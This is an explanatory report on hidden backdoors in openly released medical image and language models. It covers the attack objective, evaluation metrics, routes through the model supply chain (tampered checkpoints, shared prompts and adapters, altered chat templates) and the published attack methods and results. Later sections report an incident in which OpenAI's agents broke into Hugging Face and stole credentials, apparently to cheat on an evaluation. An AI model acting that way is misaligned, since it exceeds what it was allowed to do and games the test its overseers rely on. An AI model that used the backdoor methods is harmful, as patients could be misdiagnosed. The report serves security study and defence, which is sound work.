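# Hidden backdoors in openly released medical foundation models

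## What is a backdoored medical foundation model?

A backdoored medical foundation model is a medical AI model that works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when an input contains a hidden trigger. This triggered behaviour is the backdoor. The trigger may be a small patch in an image, noise too faint to notice, a phrase in a text or a pattern in other data. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. Medical foundation models learn from material such as X-rays, tissue slides, journal figures and clinical reports. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), run them and change them. The saved file of parameters is called a checkpoint.

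### How an image-text model classifies

An image-text model, for example, is a foundation model with two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes the vectors of mismatched images and captions apart. This approach comes from CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

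To classify an X-ray, the software writes one phrase for each possible answer, such as "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia", and encodes every phrase. It then picks the phrase whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's vector. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, write the rule as

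$$\hat{y} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(t_i)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $t_i$ the phrase for class $i$, $f_I$ and $f_T$ the two encoders, and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. The answer depends on both sides of the comparison, so anyone who can move either the image's vector or the phrases' vectors can change the diagnosis.

General-purpose CLIP is of little use on medical images. In *MedCLIP*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested it on two sets of chest X-rays with two possible answers each, and it did about as well as random guessing. Their own model, MedCLIP, takes in chest X-rays and sentences from radiology reports. Its training images come from two hospital collections, with 377,111 images from Boston and 223,415 from Stanford. The Stanford images have diagnostic labels but no public reports, so Wang and colleagues matched images to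 any sentence that mentioned the same findings, whichever patient it came from. This yields more training pairs from scarce data, but one wrong label spoils many matches. Later backdoor experiments on MedCLIP exploited this weakness.

BiomedCLIP covers a far wider range of images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained it on 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million scientific articles, including X-rays, MRI scans, microscope images and statistical charts.

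The other two models, PLIP and QuiltNet, work on histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. PLIP's data came from doctors on Twitter. Stanford HAI's *AI Researchers Tap into Medical Twitter To Create Powerful New Analysis Tool* (2023) describes how pathologists posted unfamiliar images and colleagues around the world replied in writing, in effect labelling them. The dataset holds 208,414 images with text, according to the developers' summary, *Leveraging medical Twitter to build a visual-language foundation model for pathology*. For QuiltNet, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2023), in *Quilt-1M*, took most of their million image-text pairs from 1,087 hours of teaching videos on YouTube, added tweets, research papers and web images, and trained CLIP further on the result. *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation* (2025) points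 out that nobody could check such a collection by hand. A later quality clean-up removed poor images and stray narrators, leaving 232,039 pairs, but did not look for tampering.

### From training data to hospital

A model goes through three stages between the raw data and a working tool in a hospital. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) calls these stages the model's supply chain. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same scheme to medicine.

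In the first stage, pre-training, a company or research group gathers a large body of data and trains the model on it. Hospitals mostly supply data at this stage, as the Boston and Stanford hospitals did for MedCLIP, though a large vendor may train its own model.

The developer releases the checkpoint on a public platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Other people download it, train it further, for example on clinical notes, and upload the result as a new checkpoint. A vendor may do the same before it sells a product. Several people or companies may therefore have handled the file that a hospital eventually finds, and the hospital has little evidence of who they were unless each publisher uses model signing, which ties a file to its publisher.

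During deployment, a hospital or vendor downloads the checkpoint, tests it, often adapts it again to local images and tasks, and connects it to the software clinicians use. Jin and colleagues think a deliberate attack is unlikely at this stage because the people doing the work want the model to perform well, and they see release as the vulnerable stage. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a count of incidents. It also assumes that adopters adapt the model themselves, but a hospital short of engineers may hire an outside firm to do it.

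A model can be adapted in several ways, each of which produces a different kind of file that could carry a backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. It can change every parameter, and it produces a whole new checkpoint.

Prompt learning leaves the model frozen and trains only a few input vectors. The text encoder receives $t_i = [p;\, y_i]$ instead of a hand-written phrase. Here $y_i$ is the class name and $p$ is a short run of trainable vectors placed before it, which need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts $p$ until the phrase for each class lies close to the images of that class. The method suits medicine because it works with few labelled images. In BAPLe, the trainable part was 0.1% of the model's parameters.

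An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind, each addition is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. Adapters and learned prompts are small files that people share separately from the model, so an infected version (a copy that carries a backdoor) can be a full checkpoint, a prompt or an adapter.

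### The backdoor objective

Training a model means searching for parameters that make its errors small. A backdoor comes from the same search with a second kind of error added. In the form given by Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, the search is for

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\, \eta(y)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The first sum is over clean pairs of an ordinary image $x$ and its correct label $y$, and the second is over a much smaller set of altered pairs. The function $B$ adds the trigger to an image, and $\eta$ replaces the correct label with the one the attacker wants. This is usually the same label every time, called the target class.

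The loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the desired label. If the model gives that label 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The first sum penalizes mistakes on ordinary images, and the second penalizes failures to classify triggered images as the target class.

Hanif and colleagues multiply each sum by a weight, so that an attacker can favour stealth or reliability. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same expression for language models, with text prompts and responses in place of images and labels.

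One model can do well on both sums because $x$ and $B(x)$ are different inputs, so no single input needs two labels. This holds even though the sums require contradictory labels for what a doctor would call the same picture. The parameters need to encode only one extra rule (if the trigger is present, output the target class), and a large model has ample capacity for it. The first sum doesn't penalize this rule because none of its images contains the trigger. An ordinary test set measures only the first sum, so it doesn't detect the rule either.

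In an image-text model, the rule means that the vector of a triggered image must be nearest to the phrase for the target class, while the vectors of ordinary images stay nearest to their own phrases. Jin and colleagues observed that the original MedCLIP gives an image almost the same vector with and without a patch when the patch blends into its surroundings, so an attacker has to train the model to separate the two vectors. The two requirements can also conflict. When Hanif and colleagues raised the share of altered examples well beyond what their attack needed, the model's accuracy on ordinary tissue images dropped from about 91% to 85%.

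Either the victim or the attacker can run the search that this objective defines. With data poisoning, the attacker only adds altered pairs to a training set, and the victim plants the backdoor by training as usual. With a tampered release, the attacker runs the search and publishes the result. In prompt learning, the search runs over $p$, with $\theta$ fixed. Shen and colleagues also describe attacks that need no poisoned training set on the victim's side, because the attacker directly changes the parameters of a finished model.

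### One chest X-ray, with and without a trigger

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and a hospital's model compares the patient's X-ray with two phrases, one for pneumonia and one for a normal chest. The target class is "normal" and the trigger is a small patch near the edge of the image. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| | X-ray as taken | Same X-ray with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
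| Clean checkpoint | pneumonia 0.34, normal 0.21: **pneumonia** | pneumonia 0.33, normal 0.22: **pneumonia** |
| Infected version | pneumonia 0.34, normal 0.20: **pneumonia** | pneumonia 0.17, normal 0.41: **normal** |

The lungs look the same in all four cases, and a radiologist examining the triggered image would still find the pneumonia. The answer is wrong only when the infected version is given the triggered image. A hospital that tested the infected version on its own past X-rays would get only the results in the left-hand column and notice nothing wrong.

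### Two metrics and one confusing abbreviation

Two figures describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants high clean accuracy so that the backdoor stays hidden, and a high attack success rate so that it works reliably.

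A model with no backdoor can still appear to have a high attack success rate. Suppose a harmless model correctly classifies 80 of 100 pneumonia X-rays and 80 of 100 normal ones, and adding a meaningless patch to all 200 doesn't change its answers. It labels 80 normal X-rays and 20 pneumonia X-rays "normal", so if "normal" is the target class, the apparent attack success rate is 50%. Khan and colleagues avoid most of this inflation by leaving out test images that truly belong to the target class. In the example, that lowers the rate to 20%, which is the model's ordinary error rate on pneumonia X-rays.

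To account for the remainder, Shen and colleagues also run triggered images through a clean model and report the result as a baseline. This was useful in their experiments, where one older attack, tested on a standard set of small everyday photographs, scored only 2.83% above the baseline.

The abbreviation "BA", for "backdoor accuracy", refers to two different measures in this literature. Jin and colleagues, in their attack on MedCLIP, use it for the infected model's accuracy on clean images, and call attack success "BSR". In the two BAPLe papers, Hanif and colleagues and Khan and colleagues use it for attack success. A BA of 0.99 therefore means that the model still handles ordinary X-rays very well in the MedCLIP attack paper, but that the trigger works almost every time in the BAPLe papers. A reader who compares the tables without noticing this will get the results backwards. The terms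 "clean accuracy" and "attack success rate" avoid the confusion.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In the table above, it would change the answer in the top right-hand cell. A backdoor requires someone to change the model, the prompt or the adapter beforehand, and its trigger should have little effect on a clean copy of the model.

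BAPLe is closer to an adversarial example than most backdoors are. Its attacker learns a faint noise trigger and the prompt together while the encoders stay frozen, and some of that noise might also sway a clean prompt. Neither BAPLe paper's main comparison includes the attack success rate for a clean prompt, which would show how much. The prompt seems to account for a good part of the effect, since a fixed patch with no learned noise still succeeded about 83% of the time in one of Hanif and colleagues' tests.

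A backdoor is one possible result of data poisoning. Poisoning can also be untargeted, meaning the attacker corrupts training examples just to make the model worse. This affects ordinary inputs, so it lowers clean accuracy, and a normal test has a fair chance of revealing it. Jin and colleagues study an intermediate case, which they call an untargeted backdoor attack. It still depends on a trigger, but any wrong answer counts as success, and they measure it by how far accuracy falls on triggered images.

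Medical models also often make mistakes that no attacker caused. Without further training, the versions of MedCLIP that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 74% and 77% on a balanced set of pneumonia and normal X-rays, so roughly one answer in four was wrong. A single missed pneumonia is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Evidence would be a pattern of errors toward one class that appears when an image contains a certain feature and disappears when someone removes that feature.

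A model could conceivably acquire something like a backdoor by accident. Jin and colleagues note that many medical images contain patch-like marks and that many medical datasets contain wrong labels, and they suggest that such data may be poisoned unintentionally. They do not establish whether the marks and the wrong labels coincide often enough for a model to learn a link between them.

A backdoor is different from malicious code in a model file. Some checkpoint formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file. This kind of attack targets the hospital's computer system, and may steal data or install other software without affecting any diagnosis. Security scanners can look for such code, but a backdoor consists of parameter values that look like any others, so a file free of malicious code can still carry one. Formats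 that store only numbers, such as safetensors, exclude such code but can still contain a backdoor.

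## Who could publish an infected version, and by what route?

Anyone with machine-learning skills, a good graphics card and an account on a public model platform could publish an infected version of a medical foundation model. Getting a hospital to use it is harder. The routes differ in how much access the attacker needs and whom the hospital has to trust for the attack to work.

### What the three attack papers assume

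Security researchers start from a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and the defender's resources. An attack success rate means little without one, because an attacker who controls the whole training process has a much easier task than one who can only slip a few images into someone else's dataset.

A targeted attack tries to make the model output a class the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong answer. For a chest X-ray model, the most dangerous target class would often be "normal". Jin and colleagues treat a high rate of missed disease as a sign that an attack has worked.

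The papers on MedCLIP, BAPLe and BAPLe++ make the following assumptions.

| | MedCLIP attack (Jin and colleagues) | BAPLe (Hanif and colleagues) | BAPLe++ (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted or untargeted errors | Targeted errors | Targeted errors |
| Access to the model | Downloads the model, knows its architecture and can change its parameters | Has full access to the model but trains only a prompt | Trains only a prompt and leaves the model unchanged |
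| Data | Part of the Boston X-ray collection used to train MedCLIP | A few labelled images for the hospital's task; 32 per class in the experiments | The same, supplied by the victim in one scenario |
| Computing power | No stated limit; the experiments used A6000 workstation graphics cards | Limited; one A6000 card | Limited; one RTX 3090 Ti, a card sold for gaming |
| What the victim receives | An altered checkpoint | A learned prompt | A learned prompt |
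| What the defender has | Not stated | Not stated | The original model, the suspect prompt and a small set of clean, labelled images |

All three attacks also need someone to put the trigger into an image when the model is in use. Khan and colleagues list this among the attacker's abilities.

Limited computing power restricts attackers less than Hanif and colleagues suggest. They argue that an attacker with a small budget cannot retrain a whole model, which is why BAPLe trains only a prompt. But their comparison attacks retrained the whole model on the same single graphics card, and training a prompt reduced use of that card by only about a third. For models of this size, labelled medical images are probably harder to get than computing power, though an attacker may be able to get them from a research collection, as Jin and colleagues did.

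Khan and colleagues assume that the defender has clean, labelled images. This holds in their scenario where a user sends such images to a service provider and gets a prompt back. It is less certain in their other scenario, where a user downloads a ready-made prompt from a public repository. That user may have wanted a ready-made prompt because they had few labelled images, and would then have little to test or repair it with.

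### A tampered copy under a plausible name

Jin and colleagues consider the simplest route, in which an attacker downloads a released model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result to a platform such as Hugging Face. The attacker needs no access to the developer's or the hospital's systems.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point to methods that edit selected parameters of a language model directly. An attacker could use them to plant false medical information without changing the model's benchmark scores. The model would then be wrong whenever the topic came up, even without a trigger, but it could reach a hospital by the same route as a backdoored one.

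Hospitals have good reasons to look for models on these platforms. Privacy rules often lead them to prefer models they can run on their own computers, as Goh and colleagues explain, and few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. An altered copy from an unfamiliar publisher is not suspicious in itself, because honest developers also publish adapted copies.

The hospital has to rely on the model's name, description and apparent popularity, all of which an attacker can imitate or inflate. The attacker cannot choose who downloads the file, so this route suits someone willing to harm any hospital better than someone targeting a particular one.

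### A trusted publisher's account

An attacker could publish under a name that adopters already trust, and so would not need a convincing imitation. They could steal the publisher's password or access token (a string of characters that lets software act on behalf of an account) or, if the platform allows it, register a name that its owner has given up.

Software commonly fetches a model by the names of its publisher and the model, so someone who takes control of the publisher's name could supply an altered file under it. If a hospital's system always fetches the latest version, it could receive that file without anyone at the hospital making a new decision. A hospital that keeps its own copy would be safe until it next downloaded the model. Either hospital could receive the altered file even if its trust in the real publisher was reasonable.

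### An insider or intruder at the developer

An attacker who tampers with the model at the original developer needs the most access but doesn't have to imitate anyone. The infected version is the official release, and if the developer signs its models, the signature is genuine.

Jin and colleagues think a well-known company is unlikely to publish an infected model, because they expect such companies to have sound procedures and a few poisoned examples to have little effect among huge amounts of data from many sources. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) dispute the second reason in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, typically 100 to 500, rather than their share of the training data.

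Their explanation is that training uses each example once in every pass through the data. With three to five passes, 250 poisoned examples expose the model to the backdoor 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean examples there are. This fits the backdoor objective, in which clean images do not penalize the hidden rule. But the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, many of them on standard collections of everyday images or general text. The largest image datasets that Abtahi and colleagues list have about a million images, and BiomedCLIP's training set is about 15 times that size, so applying the result to a model trained on that much data is an extrapolation.

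Abtahi and colleagues extrapolate to a scenario they call D1, in which a state-backed group, a competitor or a rogue employee compromises a vendor's training process and adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples during pre-training. The vendor sells or licenses the finished model to dozens or hundreds of institutions. Each institution fine-tunes it for local use, but the backdoor survives in every resulting model. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 50 to 200 institutions could be affected at once and that discovery would take more than a year.

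Abtahi and colleagues describe all eight of their scenarios, including D1, as projections, "not documented incidents", and they base the detection times on expert judgement. They give D1 medium confidence, their rating for scenarios supported by studies in related fields. D1 also assumes a more powerful attacker than their general threat model, in which the attacker can contribute data but has no access to the training systems.

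Their real-world precedent is SolarWinds, an attack in which intruders altered a software company's product before the company sent it to thousands of organisations. The attack shows that customers will install an altered file when it comes from a supplier they trust. It provides no evidence on whether a backdoor would survive fine-tuning at each hospital, which D1 also requires.

The vendor in D1 is commercial, although the examples include variants of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. An open release would add the problem that the developer may have no list of the hospitals using the model, and so may be unable to warn them as a vendor can warn its customers.

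### A service provider or a shared prompt

Hanif and colleagues describe a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside firm and asks for a prompt suited to its task. The firm trains a backdoored prompt and sends it back. To do this, the firm needs only a publicly available model and the hospital's images.

This attacker takes a greater personal risk than an anonymous uploader because the hospital knows whom it hired. But the firm has the advantage of knowing which hospital is using the prompt and for what purpose.

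Khan and colleagues also consider an attacker who posts the prompt on a public repository, where users combine it with their own models. The attacker may not know which models those are, so Khan and colleagues trained prompts and triggers on one model and tested them, unchanged, on another. On BiomedCLIP, the success rate of attacks trained on MedCLIP was less than 10 percentage points below that of attacks trained on BiomedCLIP itself. Attacks trained on BiomedCLIP became much weaker when used on MedCLIP. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may therefore still succeed, but not reliably.

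### A shared adapter

Adapters offer a similar route into language models. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026), a review of health care applications, describes two published attacks on LoRA adapters. One requires no training data. In the other, LoRATK, a single backdoored adapter can infect many applications as people share and combine adapters.

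The attacker only needs to make an adapter that people want to use. A hospital might take its main model from a reputable developer, check it carefully and then add a small adapter file from a stranger, perhaps to improve how the model handles discharge summaries. The checks on the main model would not cover the adapter. Aroua and colleagues add that repositories still lack signing, automatic checks for backdoors and strong records of where adapters came from.

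### A chat template

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a language model without changing its parameters. Conversational models come with a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the format the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. Otherwise, the altered templates produce the same text as the originals.

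The attacker only has to publish the altered file where victims will download it, and needs no training data, training hardware or access to the victims' systems. Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and found that the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on ordinary inputs. Their tests covered factual questions, web links and software agents, but not clinical work. This route does not apply to models without a chat template, such as MedCLIP.

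The attack exploits how people redistribute models. Developers usually release a language model at full numerical precision, and volunteers then make smaller versions that run on ordinary hardware. Many of these use GGUF, a format that packs the parameters and the template into one file. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. A hospital that wants to run a well-known model on its own machines may therefore get it from someone other than the developer. It may also treat a high download count as a sign of safety, as Fogel and colleagues note, and assume that the template only handles formatting.

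### Incidents on public repositories

Attackers have already spread malware through a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release. The security company HiddenLayer found the repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, on May 7, 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers.

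The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face before the platform removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and adds that HiddenLayer thought these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". The number of real victims is therefore unclear, but the case shows that a download count can be poor evidence of safety.

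This was malicious code, not a backdoor in a model's behaviour, but it shows that a false name and a copied description can make a harmful repository prominent. A backdoored medical model might not succeed as easily, because it has to pass a hospital's tests and stay in use, whereas a password stealer needs to run only once.

Two months later, an intruder broke into Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that someone uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. This let the intruder run code on Hugging Face's computers, steal credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it.

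The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. In a July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion as a security incident during a model evaluation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the detailed timeline Hugging Face released later. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

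In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it described as "verified clean". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the later findings, Dubach adds that the company found no unauthorized change that had shipped through its software supply chain, but warns that this does not prove the agents were unable to make one. Still, the published findings give no reason to think that anyone downloaded an altered model because of the intrusion.

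The incident does point to the platform itself as another possible route. An intruder who could change stored files might alter a model even if the publisher and the hospital did nothing wrong. Stolen credentials could also lead to the account takeovers described above, and Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Neither incident involved a medical model with a backdoor. Aroua and colleagues write that attackers upload backdoored models to repositories such as Hugging Face, but they cite a method of hiding backdoors in pre-trained models, not a case in which someone deceived a hospital. A real case could also be hard to tell apart from a model's ordinary mistakes.

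### Motives and cheaper alternatives

Abtahi and colleagues list five possible aims for someone who poisons medical AI: to harm particular groups of patients, sabotage an institution, undermine a rival health system, act on an ideology, or manipulate clinical or financial outcomes for personal gain. An attacker with any of these aims would probably compare a backdoor with simpler methods. A backdoor can take few resources to create, but it is awkward to use because the victim has to adopt the infected version, the backdoor has to survive any changes the victim makes to the model, and the trigger has to reach the right inputs.

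Someone who wants false diagnoses to support insurance claims could forge a report or submit another patient's scan without knowing anything about machine learning. A backdoor would make more sense if a model decided large numbers of claims and people rarely looked at the images, because the same trigger would work repeatedly and each scan would belong to the right patient if anyone checked. But the fraudster would have to know that the insurer was using the infected version, so a dishonest contractor would be better placed to do this than someone who uploaded the model anonymously.

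A saboteur could do immediate and obvious damage by shutting down a hospital's computers. A backdoor is slower and less certain, but its effects could pass for ordinary errors. That might appeal to a government that wanted to hide a weakness in another country's hospitals and use it during a crisis, a possibility Abtahi and colleagues raise in scenario D1. However, the hospitals might replace the model before the crisis came.

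Extortion is a weaker motive, because the attacker would probably have to show the hospital that the backdoor works to make the threat believable, and the hospital could then stop using the model. Stolen patient records give an extortionist longer-lasting leverage, since the hospital cannot take them back. Theft also pays sooner. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could profit from any Windows user who ran their script, whether or not that person used a model.

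A company that wanted to discredit a competitor's model could plant a backdoor in a copy and later announce that it had discovered the backdoor. Publishing the model's ordinary mistakes would be safer and cheaper, and there are often enough of them to discredit it.

Commercial influence over treatment is harder to dismiss. In another hypothetical scenario, Abtahi and colleagues describe a language model that recommends certain medicines when particular cues appear in a patient's notes. If doctors already write those cues, an attacker does not have to insert them. They also suggest that drug companies might want to influence prescribing and insurers to reduce payouts. For those motives, they discuss paying 200 to 500 people to pose as patients over 12 to 18 months, at an estimated total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. An infected adapter could cost far less to make, but a drug company can also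 influence prescribing legally, through means such as advertising and sales visits, without risking prosecution for tampering with medical software.

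## How are backdoors put into medical image models, and how well do they work?

Researchers have put backdoors into medical image models mainly by changing the model's parameters or by training a malicious prompt to use with the unchanged model. Both methods have produced attack success rates above 95% in laboratory tests on public image collections. But results vary greatly with the trigger, dataset and model, and several published figures need correcting or qualifying.

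### How MedCLIP matches images with sentences

Jin and colleagues attacked MedCLIP's parameters by exploiting how the model is trained. Ordinary CLIP training processes data in small batches and treats each image in a batch as having one correct caption. Many of MedCLIP's images have no report, so its training instead grades every possible image-text pairing in the batch.

Each image and each sentence has a label vector, a row of numbers recording which findings it shows or mentions. If $I_i$ is the label vector of image $i$ and $T_j$ is the label vector of sentence $j$, the score for the pair is their cosine similarity:

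$$S_{ij} = \frac{I_i \cdot T_j}{\lVert I_i\rVert\,\lVert T_j\rVert}$$

The table of all these scores is the semantic matching matrix. A score is 1 when the image and the sentence have identical labels, and 0 when their labels have nothing in common. Training turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and then minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,\log q_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_{ik}}}$$

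where $N$ is the number of images in the batch and $q_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to sentence $j$ as the match for image $i$. The higher the weight, the harder training pulls the image's vector toward that sentence.

Suppose a batch contains two sentences about pneumonia and two about normal lungs. An X-ray labelled "pneumonia" has the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, which become weights of about 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Changing its label to "normal" changes the weights to 0.13, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.37, so the X-ray is now matched most strongly with every "normal" sentence in the batch. In ordinary CLIP training, one wrong caption would match the image with only one wrong sentence.

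### BadMatch and the size of the poisoned share

Jin and colleagues used this effect in an attack they call BadMatch. They further trained the released MedCLIP with its own, unmodified procedure. In each batch, they added the trigger to some randomly chosen images and replaced their true labels with that of the target class. The matrix turned each false label into a full row of false matches, and each new batch supplied fresh sentences to match. The model gradually learned to place triggered images near the target class's sentences.

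Jin and colleagues argue that MedCLIP's training method amplifies a small number of false labels. The mechanism is plausible, but their experiments do not show how large the amplification is, because the team used only that training method and did not test the same false labels in a model trained on ordinary image-caption pairs.

The attack was close to full strength with four images per batch but much weaker with one. The paper attributes the weakness to the lack of other sentences for the image to match, but the formula suggests a simpler reason. With only one sentence to choose from, $q_{ij}$ is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so a model trained on batches of one learns nothing from any label, true or false.

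Jin and colleagues also contradict themselves about how much misaligned data the attack needs. In the abstract, they write that 0.05% is enough for 99% success, but they give the share as 0.5% for one type of trigger in the results and 5% in the conclusion.

The paper's appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, and its published algorithm uses this number as the probability of poisoning each image, so the final experiments poisoned between 5% and 20% of the images. The patch attack that reached 99% on one of the test sets needed 20%. The figure in the abstract is therefore at least 100 times too low, probably because someone wrote the proportion 0.05 as 0.05%.

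The correction matters little for a tampered release, because the attacker controls the extra training. But someone poisoning another group's dataset would find it much harder to corrupt 5% of the data, let alone 20%.

### BadDist and BadEncoder

BadMatch works through labels, while BadDist, also by Jin and colleagues, works directly on the image vectors and needs no labels. The attacker keeps the original model frozen and trains a copy of it. For an ordinary image, let $c$ be the vector from the original and $c'$ the vector from the copy. For the same image with the trigger, let these vectors be $b$ and $b'$. Averaged over the training images, the attacker minimizes

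$$L_{\text{BadDist}} = -\lambda_1\,\operatorname{sim}(c,\,c') + \lambda_2\,\operatorname{sim}(b,\,b')$$

The first term rewards the copy for giving ordinary images the same vectors as the original model does, which protects clean accuracy. The second term rewards it for moving the vectors of triggered images away from those the original model gives them. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. Since the original model gives an image nearly the same vector with and without the trigger, moving $b'$ away from $b$ also separates the triggered image from its clean counterpart.

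BadDist moves a triggered image's vector away from its old position without directing it toward a target class, so Jin and colleagues used it alone for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, they ran BadDist and then BadMatch, which ties the displaced vectors to the target class.

They compared BadDist with BadEncoder, an attack on general-purpose image encoders that Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022. A BadEncoder attacker picks a reference image, such as a handwritten digit, and trains the encoder until every triggered image gets almost the same vector as the reference. Any classifier later built on that encoder will tend to give triggered images the same class as the reference image. BadDist has no fixed target and only pushes the vectors of triggered images away from their old positions.

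The comparison slightly favours BadDist, because Jin and colleagues tuned it for MedCLIP but took BadEncoder's settings from its original paper, which did not study medical image-text models.

### Results on two sets of chest X-rays

Jin and colleagues poisoned images from MIMIC, the Boston X-ray collection, and tested the backdoored models on two other datasets: COVIDX, which contains X-rays labelled positive or negative for Covid, and RSNA, which is half pneumonia and half non-pneumonia.

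The attacks used two kinds of trigger. One was a small square patch placed where it would blend into the X-ray. The other used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in shading to fine detail. This attack mixed the strength of some slow waves from an unrelated photograph into the X-ray, which shifted its shading slightly and left the anatomy in place.

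The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. ResNet and ViT are two common designs for the image encoder.

| Test set and trigger | Encoder | BadEncoder | BadMatch | BadDist, then BadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDX, patch | ResNet | 36 (76) | 98 (75) | 99 (80) |
| COVIDX, patch | ViT | 71 (78) | 98 (79) | 99 (79) |
| COVIDX, Fourier | ResNet | 100 (73) | 91 (74) | 99 (74) |
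| COVIDX, Fourier | ViT | 100 (72) | 100 (64) | 100 (77) |
| RSNA, patch | ResNet | 57 (69) | 51 (74) | 63 (71) |
| RSNA, patch | ViT | 43 (77) | 34 (76) | 47 (75) |
| RSNA, Fourier | ResNet | 100 (66) | 92 (66) | 99 (72) |
| RSNA, Fourier | ViT | 100 (72) | 100 (67) | 100 (72) |

The Fourier trigger worked in every test. Even BadEncoder, which uses no false labels, reached a success rate of almost 100% with it. Patch triggers worked well on COVIDX, where BadMatch alone succeeded 98% of the time. Adding BadDist there barely changed the success rate, but it raised the ResNet version's clean accuracy from 75% to 80%, which was its main benefit. Running BadEncoder before BadMatch gave the ResNet version almost exactly the same result, so this gain is not specific to BadDist.

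The patch attacks on RSNA succeeded only 34% to 63% of the time, and some may not have worked at all, because an uninfected model can score about 50% on a balanced two-class set like this one. Jin and colleagues do not mention leaving out images that truly belong to the target class, and they give no success rate for an uninfected model. Some results also varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for BadEncoder on the ResNet version.

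Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the patch, a black square in a corner of the X-ray, where X-rays are often black already. On such an image, the model receives nearly the same input with and without the patch, so it cannot learn to answer differently. An attacker who uses a patch therefore has to make it visible enough for the model to detect.

The effect on clean accuracy is hard to judge because the tables don't include the original MedCLIP's accuracy on COVIDX or RSNA, but the COVIDX results suggest some damage. After BadMatch, the ViT version's clean accuracy on COVIDX was 79% with a patch trigger and 64% with the Fourier trigger. Both experiments started from the same model, so at least one must have considerably changed the model's performance on ordinary X-rays. Adding BadDist raised the 64% to 77%.

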